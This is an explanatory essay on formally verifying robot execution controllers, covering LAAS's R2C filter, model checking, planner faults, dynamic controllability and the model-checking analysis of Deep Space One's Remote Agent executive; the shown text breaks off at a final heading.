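# Formal verification of robot execution controllers as a condition for using advanced planners safely

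## What is a robot execution controller, and what does it mean to verify one?

A robot execution controller is software that sits between the part of a robot that decides what to do and the part that drives the hardware. It checks every command against a model of acceptable states, then lets the command through, rejects it, or stops an activity already under way. Verifying the controller means proving that a precisely stated property holds in a mathematical model of it, for example that no sequence of commands can make the robot drive while its arm is unstowed.

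The idea in this form comes from LAAS, a laboratory of the French national research centre CNRS in Toulouse, where Félix Ingrand and Frédéric Py built such a controller in the early 2000s. It descends from the "safety bag" used in dependable computing. *On Fault Tolerance and Robustness in Autonomous Systems*, a 2004 workshop paper by Lussier, Chatila and colleagues, describes a safety bag as a component that intercepts requested actions and rejects those that break its safety rules. On an autonomous robot, the requests come from planning software that works out its own course of action, so engineers cannot check them all beforehand.

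### From a goal to the motors

The LAAS design goes back to *An Architecture for Autonomy*, which Alami, Chatila and colleagues published in 1998. The 1998 version has a decision level that plans and supervises, an execution level that reacts to events, and a functional level whose modules process sensor data and drive the hardware. By 2004, in the version that Lussier and colleagues describe, the planner and the program that carries out its plans shared one decisional level, and the execution controller had a separate level below it. Layered designs of this sort were the most common type in complex autonomous systems, and NASA's Deep Space One probe flew with one in 1999.

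Suppose a scientist gives a planetary rover the goal "photograph that rock". The goal first goes to the planner, software that chooses and orders actions according to their estimated results. The LAAS planner, IxTeT-eXeC, treats the task as a constraint problem. Each variable, such as the time the drive starts, has a range of possible values, and constraints relate the variables to each other. For example, the drive must end before the camera starts, and the camera must finish before the evening radio contact. A plan is a choice of ranges that satisfies every constraint. One plan might be to stow the arm, drive to a spot two metres from the rock, aim the camera and take the picture. The planner needs a map, a list of possible actions and rough figures for the time and energy each action takes. It doesn't need data on the current in a wheel motor. It can take seconds to find a plan, since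 the rover can stand still while it works.

The plan then goes to the executive, the program that carries it out by refining its actions into commands and handling failures. At LAAS this is OpenPRS, which works from procedures that programmers have written. "Aim the camera" becomes a series of requests, each addressed to one module: start up the camera mount, turn it to these angles, hold it there. Each request starts an activity in the module, which reports success, failure or interruption when the activity ends. After a failure, the executive tries another way, and if it has none left, it returns the problem to the planner. A delay of seconds would be too long, because the wheels keep turning while the executive computes. *PROSKILL* (2024) presents a language that Ingrand designed for programming executives. In its drone experiment, the engine ran at 100 cycles per second, which was fast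 enough for the missions.

The LAAS execution controller, called the Request and Resource Checker (R2C), sits between the executive and the modules. It stores the requests running in each module, the latest reports, the resources in use, and a set of conditions that the developers fixed when they built the robot. It has no representation of the rock, the plan or the goal. When a drive request arrives, R2C checks the conditions for driving against the current state and rejects the request if any is false. Every request has to wait for this check, so the developers make it fast by compiling the conditions beforehand into a decision diagram, a graph that evaluates a logical formula by testing each variable at most once along a path.

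Whatever gets through goes to the functional level. LAAS engineers build its modules with a tool called GenoM, which generates the structure that all modules share. One module runs the camera, another the wheels, another the arm. These modules have the tightest deadlines in the robot and the least information about the robot as a whole. The wheel module has speeds and motor commands but no information about the arm, so it is not a natural place to enforce a rule that links the two.

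Suppose a programmer writes the executive's procedure for stowing the arm but omits the case in which the arm jams halfway. When the arm jams, the procedure ends as if it had succeeded, and the executive requests the next action in the plan, which is to drive. Lussier and colleagues distinguish between faults, errors and failures. The missing case is a fault, which may lie dormant for years. The arm being out while a drive request is pending is an error, a part of the system's state that can lead to a failure, which here would be a broken arm. R2C can respond to the error even though nobody has found the fault, which remains in the procedure. The arm module has never reported a completed stowing, so the condition for driving is false and R2C blocks the request. The executive then handles this like any other failed request.

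### The executive and the filter

Lussier and colleagues use "execution control" for the executive's work of supervising a plan and reacting to failures, while Ingrand and Py use it for the filter. An executive can initiate actions by selecting procedures, sending requests and trying again, whereas an execution controller in the strict sense can only block or stop actions. Developers can therefore write the controller's rules without knowing the missions, and the rules still hold when somebody replaces the planner. But the controller cannot initiate a task such as photographing the rock, so it cannot compensate for an executive that sends no sensible requests.

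Many robots do not fit this distinction neatly. Many current executives are behaviour trees, which came to robotics from video games. *A formal implementation of Behavior Trees to act in robotics* (Ingrand, 2025) sets out to make them verifiable. The root of the tree sends a "tick" down to its children, and each node that receives one returns success, failure or running. Photographing the rock could be a Sequence node with four children, of which the first is a condition (is the battery charged?) and the other three are actions (drive, aim, take the picture). The Sequence ticks them from left to right and fails as soon as one fails. A Fallback node above it could then tick a second branch, such as a photograph from farther away. The condition node acts partly as a filter, since it can end the sequence before the drive starts, but it protects only the branch where the programmer put it.

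*Cross-layer Formal Verification of Robotic Systems* (2024) describes RobotLanguage, which moves the filter further into the executive. Its basic unit is the skill, such as "goto", which moves the robot a given distance. For each skill, the designer writes a precondition that must hold before the skill starts, an invariant that must stay true while it runs, and its effects on shared resources such as motion and battery. If "arm stowed" is both the precondition and the invariant of "goto", the program that carries out the plan contains the same rule that a separate controller would enforce.

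The filter can also be built into the robot's functional level. In *A Verifiable and Correct-by-Construction Controller for Robot Functional Levels*, Bensalem, de Silva and colleagues (2013) synthesised an execution controller this way for a LAAS robot and then verified the resulting level. Other researchers have kept the filter separate. Ingrand describes a checker, published by Colledanchise and colleagues in 2021, that sits between a behaviour tree and the robot and behaves like a safety bag. Some designs combine the executive and the controller in one program, and a proof about the filtering alone would leave much of that program unexamined, so work on verification has had to cover executives as well as controllers.

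### Formal methods, states and model checking

A formal method is a technique that proves or refutes a precisely stated property of a mathematical model of a system. Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019) define the term a little more broadly in their survey, *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, as mathematically based techniques for specifying and verifying software. Reviews, coding rules, rules of thumb and testing are informal methods. Driving the rover a thousand times and watching the arm is a useful test, but it doesn't prove what will happen on the next drive. Luckcuck and colleagues accept that testing, in the field or in simulation, is enough for many engineered systems, but they think it is insufficient for autonomous robots, which depend on sophisticated decision-making software and increasingly work where mistakes are dangerous.

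Engineers often group verification and validation as "V&V", but the terms have different meanings. Verifying a system means establishing that it has a stated property, while validating it means establishing that this property is what people need. For example, a proof that R2C never passes a drive request while the variable "arm" is "unstowed" is verification. Discovering that the variable is "stowed" when a bent arm sticks out past the wheels is part of validation, and no proof about R2C would have revealed it.

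A proof about a controller concerns the states and transitions in a model of it. A state assigns a value to every variable in the model, and a transition is a step from one state to another caused by an event, such as the start of a drive. For example, a toy rover might have three variables with two values each: the arm is stowed or unstowed, the wheels are stopped or turning, and the camera is idle or busy. This gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states. The rule "never drive while the arm is unstowed" forbids the two states in which the arm is unstowed and the wheels are turning, one with the camera idle and one with it busy.

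Model checking is the automatic exploration of every state that the model can reach, to see whether a property holds. The rover starts with the arm stowed, the wheels still and the camera idle. Without a controller, the search reaches a forbidden state in two steps: take out the arm, start to drive. The obvious repair is a condition on the drive request, which the controller now accepts only if the arm is stowed. A second search still finds a forbidden state, because the rover can drive first and take out the arm on the way. A programmer who thinks of the rule as a rule about driving can easily miss this. Add the condition that the arm may leave its place only while the wheels stand still, and the search visits six states, finds no way into the other two, and ends. (A realistic model would count the arm as out from the moment the controller accepts the request to move it until the module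 reports it back in place.)

The result covers command sequences of any length, which no amount of test driving could do. But it applies only to this model, and the method needs more computation as models grow. Each added two-valued variable doubles the number of possible states, so twenty variables give more than a million. Ingrand names this "state explosion" as a limit on the model-checking tools he uses. Ingrand's (2018) slides on robot software list other formal techniques, including theorem proving, which derives the property by logical steps instead of visiting states, and runtime verification, which checks a system as it runs.

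### What a property can express

The arm rule is a safety property: it states that something bad never happens. If the rover breaks the rule, a record of the run up to that moment is proof enough. A liveness property states that something good eventually happens, for example that a request for a photograph eventually leads to a photograph. No finite record can refute it, since the photograph might still come. With a deadline of thirty seconds it turns into a safety property, because a record of thirty-one seconds without a photograph settles the matter. In linear temporal logic, a notation in which G means "always" and F means "eventually", the two statements (without the deadline) are:

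- G ¬(driving ∧ unstowed)
- G (photo requested → F photo taken)

A controller that rejects every request satisfies the first formula but is useless, so engineers also check that the robot can get something done. Bensalem and colleagues verify that their functional level is free of deadlock, a state in which no process can proceed because each is waiting for another. On the rover, the wheel module might be waiting for the camera to release the power supply while the camera waits for a report that the wheels have stopped. For behaviour trees, Ingrand checks whether a given node can ever succeed, and whether a robot in one state will reach another within some time interval.

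Some rules need a richer model than on-off variables. Ingrand's 2018 slides list properties to check on a driverless shuttle. One is that the door stays shut while the shuttle moves, which has the same form as the arm rule and needs only on-off variables. Others are that the shuttle stops in time for an obstacle and keeps to its path within set bounds. These depend on speeds, distances and delays, so a model has to include those quantities before anyone can prove that the properties hold.

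### Before the mission and during it

Offline verification takes place before the robot acts and covers every run the model allows. For the rover, it would show that no sequence of requests leads to driving with the arm out. Online verification, also called runtime verification, takes place while the robot acts and covers only the current run. It would check the rover's current drive request against the arm's current position. A runtime monitor only watches the running system and reports violations, while an execution controller also intervenes.

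*PROSKILL* uses the same model for offline and online checks. A model checker explores it offline. On the robot, an engine runs it, calling commands and receiving events, and issues a warning or error if, for instance, a state variable changes in a way the program does not allow. Each check can catch errors that the other misses. The offline search of the toy rover's states found the missing condition on the arm before the rover moved, whereas an online check without that condition would have let the rover extend its arm while driving at full speed. But the offline search cannot include an event that the modeller left out, while an online check might catch it if a report from the modules reflects it.

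### The claim

In *An Execution Control System for Autonomous Robots*, Ingrand and Py (2002) used the controller to protect the robot from faulty commands issued by the decisional level. Their tool checked its constraints online, and they mentioned offline checking of more complex temporal properties as a possible extension.

By 2004, when Py and Ingrand published *Dependable execution control for autonomous robots*, the proposal included offline validation. They argue that robots and satellites must make decisions to do complicated tasks in varied surroundings, but that decision-making software and increasingly complex functional modules make the whole system harder to keep safe and dependable. They therefore propose placing a controller between the decisional software and the functional modules. Its builders synthesise it from a model of acceptable and dangerous states and can validate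 it formally, and it responds within a bounded time. Py and Ingrand report that, on their laboratory's mobile robots, the controller caught design errors in the decisional components in real time, and that these errors would have had disastrous consequences. The claim about consequences is the designers' judgement of their own robots.

This argument has two parts. A filter should stand between the planner and the robot, and that filter should be formally proven correct. One can accept the first part without the second, since a small, well-tested filter might seem enough. One reason to want a proof is that, in the toy rover example, a rule with an obvious meaning turned out to need two conditions. Another is that a program that only compares requests with rules may be small enough to verify even when the planner is not.

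In *Recent Trends in Formal Validation and Verification of Autonomous Robots Software* (2019), Ingrand goes further. He doubts that the public, insurers and certification agencies will let autonomous systems fly or drive about unless their makers prove the most critical software robust. He cites aeronautics, railways, nuclear plants and medical devices as precedents, since their software needs certification. But he writes only that certification "possibly" involves formal methods, so the precedents support compulsory scrutiny better than compulsory proof.

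A filter of this kind, even one proven correct, can also allow a series of requests that are each acceptable when they arrive but together lead to a bad result. The rover could photograph the wrong rock all day, or drive so far that its battery runs out before it can get back. The controller stops the long drive only if someone wrote a rule about saving enough battery for the return trip. The 2025 survey *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* cites Leahy and colleagues' list of grand challenges for verifying autonomous systems, in which the first category is requirements and specifications.

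## Why can the planner not be relied on to keep the robot safe?

When a planner controlled NASA's Deep Space One probe in 1999, nobody on the ground could inspect a plan before the probe carried it out. In *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner*, Smith, Feather and Muscettola (2000) describe how they tested that planner before the flight. They write that a planner can fail either by finding no plan in the time allowed or by producing a plan whose commands violate the spacecraft's requirements. The planner had billions of possible inputs, but the team ran 289 test cases, which took six work-weeks and were chosen around the mission they expected to fly.

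All the testing together found 193 defects. Of these, 51 concerned incorrect plans, 33 concerned plans that did not arrive in time, and the rest were in the interfaces and the planning engine. The planner showed no faults in flight, although the executive running alongside it deadlocked. Smith and colleagues still had no objective measure of the planner's reliability. The team had found one bug by luck, because it depended on particular values of the ion engine's start-up time, the time left before the next navigation pictures, and the length of a turn. Each of these can take any value in a range, and the testers had tried only a few values per parameter, which they chose mainly by intuition.

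Lussier and colleagues call such a defect a fault, but a failed plan does not always indicate one. Powell, Arlat and colleagues (2011) note in *Tolerance of Design Faults* that a correct plan can fail because of an adverse situation, such as an obstacle missing from the map.

### Wrong and incomplete action models

A planner typically consists of an engine that searches for a plan and a domain model that describes the objects, the possible actions and their constraints. If the model is wrong, even an engine that works perfectly can produce a dangerous plan.

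In the model of the rover, the action "drive from A to B" might have two conditions (the rover is at A, the arm is stowed), one effect (the rover is at B) and a duration. If the modeller forgets the condition about the arm, the fault can go unnoticed as long as every mission consists of photographs and the photograph action happens to require a stowed arm. Then someone asks for soil samples at two rocks. The engine accepts the plan "sample, drive, sample" because it satisfies every constraint in the model, although the rover would drive with its arm out.

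Other models contain no false statements but are incomplete. *Interleaving Temporal Planning and Execution* (Lemai and Ingrand, 2003) describes IxTeT, a LAAS planner that assumes each action will have the effects written in the model. The model doesn't cover what happens if an action fails. An extension, IxTeT-eXeC, deals with failures after they happen. In the paper's example, a robot with two arms drops an object while carrying it. The program cancels the links between the failed carrying action and the later actions that relied on it. It keeps all the actions already in the plan and adds new ones to go back and fetch the object. The repair took 29 search steps, spread over two one-second cycles, and left one unnecessary trip in the plan. Lemai and Ingrand call this technique "safe" only where no failure is fatal and the robot can always recover, and replanning can't repair damage such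 as a broken arm.

### Heuristics in the search

IxTeT starts with an incomplete plan and looks for flaws in it, such as a goal that no action achieves yet, two actions that might conflict, or a resource that too many actions use at once. It picks a flaw and a way to resolve it, then repeats this until no flaws remain. If a choice leaves a flaw that can't be resolved, it goes back and tries another. Heuristics, or rules of thumb, determine which choices it tries first.

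A poor heuristic changes the order of the search but not the test for flaws, so it tends to cause late plans more often than wrong ones. Lemai and Ingrand describe IxTeT as complete, meaning it will find a solution if one exists, but completeness doesn't limit how long the search can take. Smith and colleagues point out that their planner's search space grows exponentially, so there will always be inputs for which a plan exists but the planner cannot find it in time.

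A late plan is dangerous when the robot has no safe way to wait for it. Before requesting a plan, Deep Space One's executive put the probe into an idle state where it could safely stay indefinitely. A rover on flat ground can also wait. A car on a motorway can't safely stop in its lane, so a slow search is a safety problem even if every plan is correct.

### Procedures outside the planner's model

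The executive's hand-written procedures include their own ways to recover from failures. For example, if one camera fails, the LAAS executive may take the picture with a spare instead of reporting a failure to the planner. Lemai and Ingrand attribute these local recoveries to good engineering practice, such as flipping a switch off and on again when it seems stuck, rather than to explicit planning.

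This makes the robot more robust, but it can also turn a correct plan into commands that the plan's author, human or machine, never considered. Suppose the rover's spare camera sits on its arm. If the main camera fails, the procedure unfolds the arm, takes the picture and reports success. The planner's model of "photograph" includes no effect on the arm, because the modeller was thinking of the main camera. The next action is a drive, which requires the arm to be stowed, and the model still represents it as stowed. The fault lies in the mismatch between the model, which is adequate for the normal procedure, and the backup procedure, which does take a picture. A test that never disables the main camera won't reveal this mismatch.

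### Commands that run in parallel

IxTeT's plans leave the order of two actions open where nothing in the model requires one to come first. This lets the robot work on several things at once, but it also means that the requests that carry out different actions can interleave in many orders. Two procedures of four requests each can interleave in 8!/(4! × 4!) = 70 orders, and three such procedures in 12!/(4! × 4! × 4!) = 34,650. Each run of the robot follows one of these orders, and small differences in processor load determine which.

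Powell and colleagues observed this effect in simulated rovers. Because the subsystems and the operating system ran asynchronously, task scheduling could differ between runs of the same mission, and some runs missed goals even when the planner contained no injected fault.

Parallel actions also make it harder to keep the plan accurate. When an action fails, IxTeT-eXeC normally enters the reported state into the plan. But if that state conflicts with something another running action requires, IxTeT-eXeC leaves it out of the plan, because it assumes the other action is proceeding normally until that action reports a failure. On the rover, a failed arm test might report "arm out" during a drive that requires "arm stowed". The plan would keep the value "stowed" and the drive would continue.

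### Consistent plans that run out of time

A plan can also fail because the planner handles a duration as if the robot could choose it. Suppose a drive takes between 5 and 7 minutes, depending on the ground. A photograph follows and takes 4 minutes, and it must be finished when a radio contact begins, 10 minutes after the start of the drive. With s for the start of the drive, e for its end and p for the end of the photograph, the constraints are:

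- 5 ≤ e − s ≤ 7
- p − e = 4
- p − s ≤ 10

IxTeT propagates constraints like these through triangles of time points, using the bounds on two sides to tighten the bound on the third. Here the drive's duration is e − s = (p − s) − (p − e) ≤ 10 − 4 = 6, so the planner narrows it from 5–7 minutes to 5–6. It finds no contradiction and therefore treats the plan as consistent.

This inference is unsound because the terrain determines how long the drive takes, and it can still take 6.5 minutes. If all durations from 5 to 7 minutes are equally likely, half of all attempts will fail. Lemai and Ingrand acknowledge that propagation can narrow the range of durations allowed for an action even when the robot doesn't control how long it takes, and that IxTeT-eXeC can only detect afterwards that the action has run out of time. In their design, the robot then has to abandon the plan and make a new one. Missing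 a radio contact is a nuisance, but if the deadline is nightfall and the rover needs sunlight to stay warm, missing it can destroy the rover.

Lemai and Ingrand listed checking plans for dynamic controllability, a property that Morris, Muscettola and Vidal described in 2001, as a remedy for future work. The robot chooses when some events happen, such as the start of a drive, but the timing of others, such as the end of the drive, depends on the environment. A plan is dynamically controllable if the robot can choose its times using only what it has already observed and still satisfy every constraint, for all possible values of the durations it doesn't control.

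The plan above fails this check. If the drive takes 7 minutes, the photograph ends after 11 minutes, and nothing the rover does during the drive can prevent that. So before the rover moves, the planner rejects the plan and looks for another, perhaps one with a 3-minute photograph, which fits even after the slowest drive.

The word "dynamic" matters because many good plans cannot follow a fixed timetable. Suppose the rover must start its photograph at least 1 minute after the drive ends, so that the mast stops shaking, and at most 2 minutes after. No fixed start time works, because a 7-minute drive requires a start at minute 8 or later and a 5-minute drive requires one at minute 7 or earlier. The plan is still dynamically controllable because the rover can wait for the report that the drive has ended and start the photograph 1 minute later.

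Now suppose the camera has to begin warming up between 1 and 2 minutes before the drive ends. The rover must start the warm-up by minute 4, in case the drive ends at minute 5. But if the drive ends at minute 7, a start at minute 4 is too early. A suitable start time exists for each duration, but the rover would have to be able to predict the drive's duration to choose it, so the plan is not dynamically controllable.

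The guarantee holds only if the drive's duration falls within the stated range. In soft sand the drive might take 9 minutes, which the strategy doesn't cover. Dynamic controllability removes a fault in the reasoning about time, but it can't correct a wrong number in the action model.

### Using two planners

If engineers cannot remove every fault from a planner, they can try to build a system that tolerates some. *Fault tolerant planning* presents this approach for planners that reason about time, arguing that neither formal verification nor intensive testing can yet guarantee that all development faults are removed. Lussier and colleagues published experiments on the approach in 2007, which Powell and colleagues summarise.

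Fault-tolerant systems often run several versions of a program and let them vote. This doesn't work well for planners, because two correct plans for the same goals may look nothing alike. The LAAS researchers instead used a coordinator, FTplan, that switches to a second planner when something goes wrong with the first. Their design has four ways to detect an error:

- A timer catches a search that takes too long.
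- A plan analyser checks a plan before the robot carries it out.
- A failure detector notices when an action in the plan fails.
- A goal checker compares the goals with what the robot has achieved so far.

They built all of these except the plan analyser, whose design they considered a research topic in its own right.

The experiment compared two simulated planetary rovers. Robot1 used a single, mature domain model that had already run on a real robot. RobotFT used that model and a second one that the researchers had deliberately made different. For instance, the first model represented positions as coordinates and the second as named places. The rovers had to photograph targets, communicate with an orbiter at set times and return to their starting point.

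The researchers then introduced faults into the first model on both robots with a mutation tool, a program that makes small changes to code. For each of 28 mutations, they ran every combination of four missions and four sets of obstacles three times, which gave 48 runs per mutation of about 20 minutes each. In the hardest combination, the rover had to reach five photo locations, send data in four time windows and get around five long, thin obstacles in an area of 12 by 12 metres. Even a planner without injected faults often found no solution with these obstacles.

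When faults were present, RobotFT missed fewer goals of every type than Robot1. Powell and colleagues report an improvement in failed missions of 41% in the three easier worlds and 29% in all four, counting a mission as failed if the rover missed even one goal. They do not specify whether these are relative reductions or percentage points. RobotFT with a faulty first model still did worse than Robot1 with a fault-free one. The researchers attribute this to FTplan detecting an incorrect plan only after its execution had failed, when it could be too late to achieve some goals.

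These results support redundancy as a way to complete more missions, but they are weaker evidence about safety, because the researchers counted photographs, communications and returns, not collisions or damage. Switching to a better planner does not keep a rover safe if it has already broken its arm. The experiment also favoured RobotFT because all the injected faults were in the first model, so the second could take over. In practice both models might contain the same mistake, and Powell and colleagues identify related faults between versions as a main cause of failure in this type of software.

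FTplan itself has to work, so its designers wanted it to be simple enough that they could show, or assume, that it had no faults. The same reasoning supports using a small controller to check commands.

### The argument for a separate controller

The case for putting a verified controller below the planner can be set out in four premises:

1. Engineers cannot show that the planner and the procedures are free of dangerous faults.
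2. The controller is much smaller, so they can verify it.
3. Its specification stays the same when the planner, the procedures or the mission change.
4. Every command passes through it before it reaches the hardware.

A proof about the controller establishes limits on what the robot can do, whatever the planner requests, so it still holds if the planner is replaced. The proof covers only the properties in the specification.

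The controller stays small only if its rules need little information. It can enforce "never drive with the arm out" by checking whether the robot is driving and whether the arm is out. But to enforce "always keep enough battery to return", it has to estimate the way back, the slope and the energy use, which is close to planning. A controller with many rules like this would begin to have a planner's problems, including a model of the world that may be wrong.

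Rules are stable when they come from the hardware. The arm is fragile on every mission, even if the goals change overnight. Shortly before Deep Space One's experiment, the team had to cut the planning period from six days to two and drop five goals. Smith and colleagues call it fortunate that no new bugs appeared, because there would have been little time to fix them. A separate arm rule would have needed no change in such a case. But if a later mission requires the rover to drag a sensor behind it with the arm extended, the developers have to revise the rule and repeat the proof.

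Every request must also pass through the controller. According to Lemai and Ingrand, LAAS's R2C checks the requests that modules send each other as well as those from the executive, and it receives every report that comes back. It would not check speeds that a maintenance tool wrote directly to the motors. The reports must also be accurate, because R2C reconstructs the robot's state from past requests and reports. If a broken sensor reports that the arm is stowed when it isn't, the controller will let the rover drive, even though every request has passed through it.

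Refusing or stopping a command must also leave the robot in an acceptable state, a condition that is implicit in the four premises. This is easy to ensure for a slow rover and much harder for an aircraft.

### Checking plans and models directly

The premise that planners cannot be verified is disputable. In *Verification of Autonomous Robots*, Ingrand argues that most of the models used for planning and acting, except learned ones, are already amenable to formal verification and validation, so he concentrates on the functional modules. The exception matters more now that some robots use language models to write plans, but it does not cover the classical planners discussed here, which remain amenable to formal methods.

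The simplest check is a plan validator, which replays a finished plan step by step. Starting from the initial state, it tests each action's conditions before applying its effects, then tests whether the goals hold at the end. If the rover begins with its arm out, the validator rejects "drive, photograph" at the first step and accepts "stow the arm, drive, photograph". VAL is a well-known validator for plans in PDDL, a standard language for planning problems. Replaying a plan is much easier than finding one, so the validator can be a short program without search heuristics, and it can catch bugs in the planning engine.

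A validator that uses the planner's own domain model inherits that model's faults. If the model omits the condition that the arm must be stowed before a drive, the validator accepts a plan to drive with the arm out. The Deep Space One team avoided this by testing plans against separate requirements. Spacecraft engineers reviewed the requirements in English, and an automated checker compared each plan with a formal-logic version of them. This can expose an error in the model, but only if the error shows up in a plan that someone generates and checks.

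Domain-model checking covers all plans. It treats the actions as transitions and searches for any sequence that the model permits but the requirements forbid. A classical planning model has finitely many objects, and its facts are either true or false, so it has finitely many states. An exhaustive search can therefore always determine, in principle, whether such a sequence exists. Models with time and unbounded quantities are harder to check. Smith and colleagues would ideally have proved that their domain model implied the requirements. They thought this was possible for some requirements but "almost certainly undecidable in general", meaning that no algorithm could answer every such question. This is compatible with Ingrand's view, because a model can be precise enough for formal analysis even if some of its properties can't be proved.

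So he is right that "planners cannot be verified" is too strong. A team with a classical planner can validate each plan and prove useful properties of its domain model, and both would have caught some of the faults described above. But neither checks that the model matches the robot. For the rover whose spare camera is on the arm, the validator accepts "photograph, drive", and a model checker confirms that no plan in the model drives with the arm out. Both results are correct for the model, but the model doesn't include the procedure that unfolds the arm. An execution controller would block the drive, because it uses the arm module's report rather than the effects the planner predicted.

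The controller's protection depends on its rules being independent of the planner's model. Suppose an engineer wrongly thinks that the arm clears the ground when half folded, and writes this into both the rules and the model. The planner will schedule a drive with the arm half folded, and the controller will allow it.

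## What did model checking find in a flight executive that testing had missed?

Deep Space One's planner ran without a fault in flight, but the executive alongside it stopped on the second day. Two years earlier, researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center had used a model checker to find an error of the same form in another part of that executive. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues describe both episodes in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*.

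The planner and the executive were part of a software package called Remote Agent. It also included Livingstone, a program that used commands and sensor readings to infer which parts of the spacecraft had failed. The executive ran many tasks concurrently by having them take turns on the processor, and a scheduler determined when to switch between them.

Two runs of the same test could therefore differ, as with the simulated rovers that Powell and colleagues studied. Pecheur's *Model Checking for Autonomy Software* illustrates this with two processes that each read a shared number and write back that number plus one. If the number starts at 0, it ends at 2 when one process finishes before the other begins, but at 1 when both read it before either writes.

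### The lock table and the daemon

Part of the executive did work similar to an execution controller's. It was meant to prevent conflicts between tasks, such as one needing the camera on while another tries to turn it off. Each task had to lock a property, such as "camera on", in a table before bringing it about.

A lock can't stop hardware from failing, so the executive also kept a database of the properties that currently held on board. A daemon, or background program, compared the database with the table of locks, and recovery could start only if it noticed a mismatch. If the table listed "camera on" as locked and achieved but the database showed the camera off, the daemon had to interrupt every task that relied on the camera. The executive then tried to restore the property, either by its own methods or with a repair suggested by Livingstone. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais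 and colleagues, 2000) explains that if this took too long, the executive put the spacecraft into a safe waiting state and requested a new plan.

### Checking the model with SPIN

In April and May 1997, the Ames group modelled this part of the executive for SPIN, a model checker from Bell Labs. SPIN takes a set of processes written in a language called PROMELA and explores the orders in which their steps can interleave. To save work, it skips orders that make no difference to the result, as when two processes each change a variable that the other never uses.

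The Lisp code had about 3,000 lines and the model had 500. The group kept the operations on the lock table, left out most other details, and included only a few tasks and properties to limit the number of states. They made these simplifications by judgement, without proving that the model preserved the program's errors. Every error they found in the model was also in the Lisp code, but the code may have contained others that the model left out, so finding no errors in the model would have been weak evidence that the code had none.

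The group checked two properties:

- **Release:** a task releases all its locks before it terminates.
- **Abort:** if the database and an entry in the lock table become inconsistent, all tasks that rely on that lock terminate, either by themselves or because the daemon aborts them.

Release is a safety property. The group wrote it as an assertion at the end of each task, a condition that SPIN tests whenever a run reaches that point. Abort is a liveness property, which in linear temporal logic becomes:

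- G (property broken → F tasks informed)

SPIN can refute a formula like this because the model has finitely many states. An endless run must eventually revisit a state, and from there it can repeat the same loop forever. SPIN builds an automaton that accepts exactly the runs that violate the formula, combines it with the model, and searches for a reachable loop that the automaton accepts. If SPIN finds one, it prints the steps that lead to the violation; if none exists, the formula holds for the model.

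The searches typically covered between 3,000 and 200,000 states and took between half a second and 20 seconds. People spent about 12 person-weeks over six calendar weeks building the model, and about one more week doing the checking.

Model checking found five errors. One violated the release property, three violated the abort property, and the fifth was a minor inefficiency in which a piece of code ran twice instead of once. The first four came from processes interleaving in ways the programmers had not expected.

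The release error was confined to one operation. The programmers knew that the daemon might interrupt a task at any time, so they made interrupted tasks release their locks before ending, but they did not protect the release operation from interruption. If a property broke just as a task was about to release its lock on it, the daemon could interrupt the task, which would then end with the lock still in the table.

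*Formal analysis of a space-craft controller using SPIN* (Havelund, Lowry and Penix, 2001) reports that the executive's programmers thought these errors would not have been found otherwise and considered one of them a major design flaw. Nobody had run tests to check whether the errors would have been missed, but for one kind of error, later testing and the flight came close to checking this.

### Sleeping through an event

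This error was in the daemon and was one of the three that violated the abort property. When the daemon has nothing to do, it sleeps, using no processor time until an event wakes it. Any change to the lock table or the database signals such an event.

The programmers had foreseen that an event might arrive while the daemon was still busy with the previous one. They gave each kind of event a counter that goes up with every signal, and the daemon goes to sleep only if the counters haven't changed since it last looked. This covers the whole period of checking except for a short gap at the end:

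1. The daemon compares the lock table with the database and finds them consistent.
2. It checks the counters for new events. There are none, so its next step is to sleep.
3. Before it takes that step, the scheduler switches to another process. The camera fails, the database changes, and the event counter goes up. The daemon isn't asleep yet, so the signal has nothing to wake.
4. The scheduler switches back to the daemon, which has already done its test and goes to sleep.

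The tasks that need the camera now keep running without it. A later event would wake the daemon, which would detect the mismatch, but one may never occur. This is a race condition, an error in which the outcome depends on which of two processes acts first.

The group proposed putting the test and the sleep into a critical section, a stretch of code that the scheduler may not interrupt, so that no event can come between them. If an event comes before the test, the counter has changed and the daemon stays awake. If it comes after the daemon has gone to sleep, the signal wakes it. Protecting only one of the two steps would still allow an event to come between them.

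### The deadlock in May 1999

Remote Agent took control of Deep Space One at 11:04 a.m. Pacific time on 17 May 1999. By 7 a.m. the next day it had achieved 70% of the experiment's objectives, and then the executive stopped. According to Energy Daily's *HAL Gets A Bug In Deep Space* (1999), the first sign of the problem was that Remote Agent did not command the ion engine to shut down when expected.

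The cause was another unprotected gap between a test and a sleep, this time in code that coordinated a planner process with an executive process. Call the processes P and Q. P waits for a signal from Q and then sends one back, which Q needs before it can continue. P checked for a new signal, found none, and went to sleep, but Q's signal had arrived between the check and the sleep. Q then waited for P's reply. The deadlock was permanent because each process was waiting for a signal that only the other could send, whereas in the 1997 error an unrelated event could still have woken the daemon.

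The same software had gone through more than 300 hours of system-level testing on a flight testbed at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) without deadlocking. Runs on simpler and faster testbeds had helped the team find and fix between 100 and 200 bugs over 18 months. But testers don't control the scheduling, and more hours on the same testbed may largely repeat the same timings, while the flight produced timings that the tests had not. A model checker explores the scheduler's possible choices, so it checks unlikely orderings as well as common ones.

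The deadlock is weaker evidence that such bugs are dangerous. The rest of Remote Agent and the spacecraft stayed healthy, and the mission had arranged for a single command, from the ground or from the probe's fault protection, to switch off the whole experiment. The engineers found the bug by late Tuesday afternoon using data from the spacecraft, without a model checker. On Friday they ran a six-hour scenario that achieved the remaining 30% of the objectives. They had written a patch, but the mission did not send it because it had had too little testing and the problem was very unlikely to recur. Havelund and colleagues conclude that errors of this kind can compromise a system's safety. That is plausible for a vehicle that has to react quickly, but on this flight the experiment lost about three days.

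A separate command filter would probably not have helped either, since the executive failed to send a command the plan required rather than sending a forbidden one. To catch the fault, a controller would need a rule with a time limit, such as "stop the engine if no shutdown command has come by the end of the planned burn".

The case also doesn't show that the 1997 study, as carried out, could have prevented the deadlock. The study's purpose was to evaluate the technique, and the team had neither the assignment nor the resources to check the whole executive. The programmers also wrote the faulty module after the study ended, so the result for the lock table could not cover it. That result did give the developers a pattern to look for, and a reviewer who searched the new code for a test followed by an unprotected wait might have found the bug by reading.

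### The weekend search

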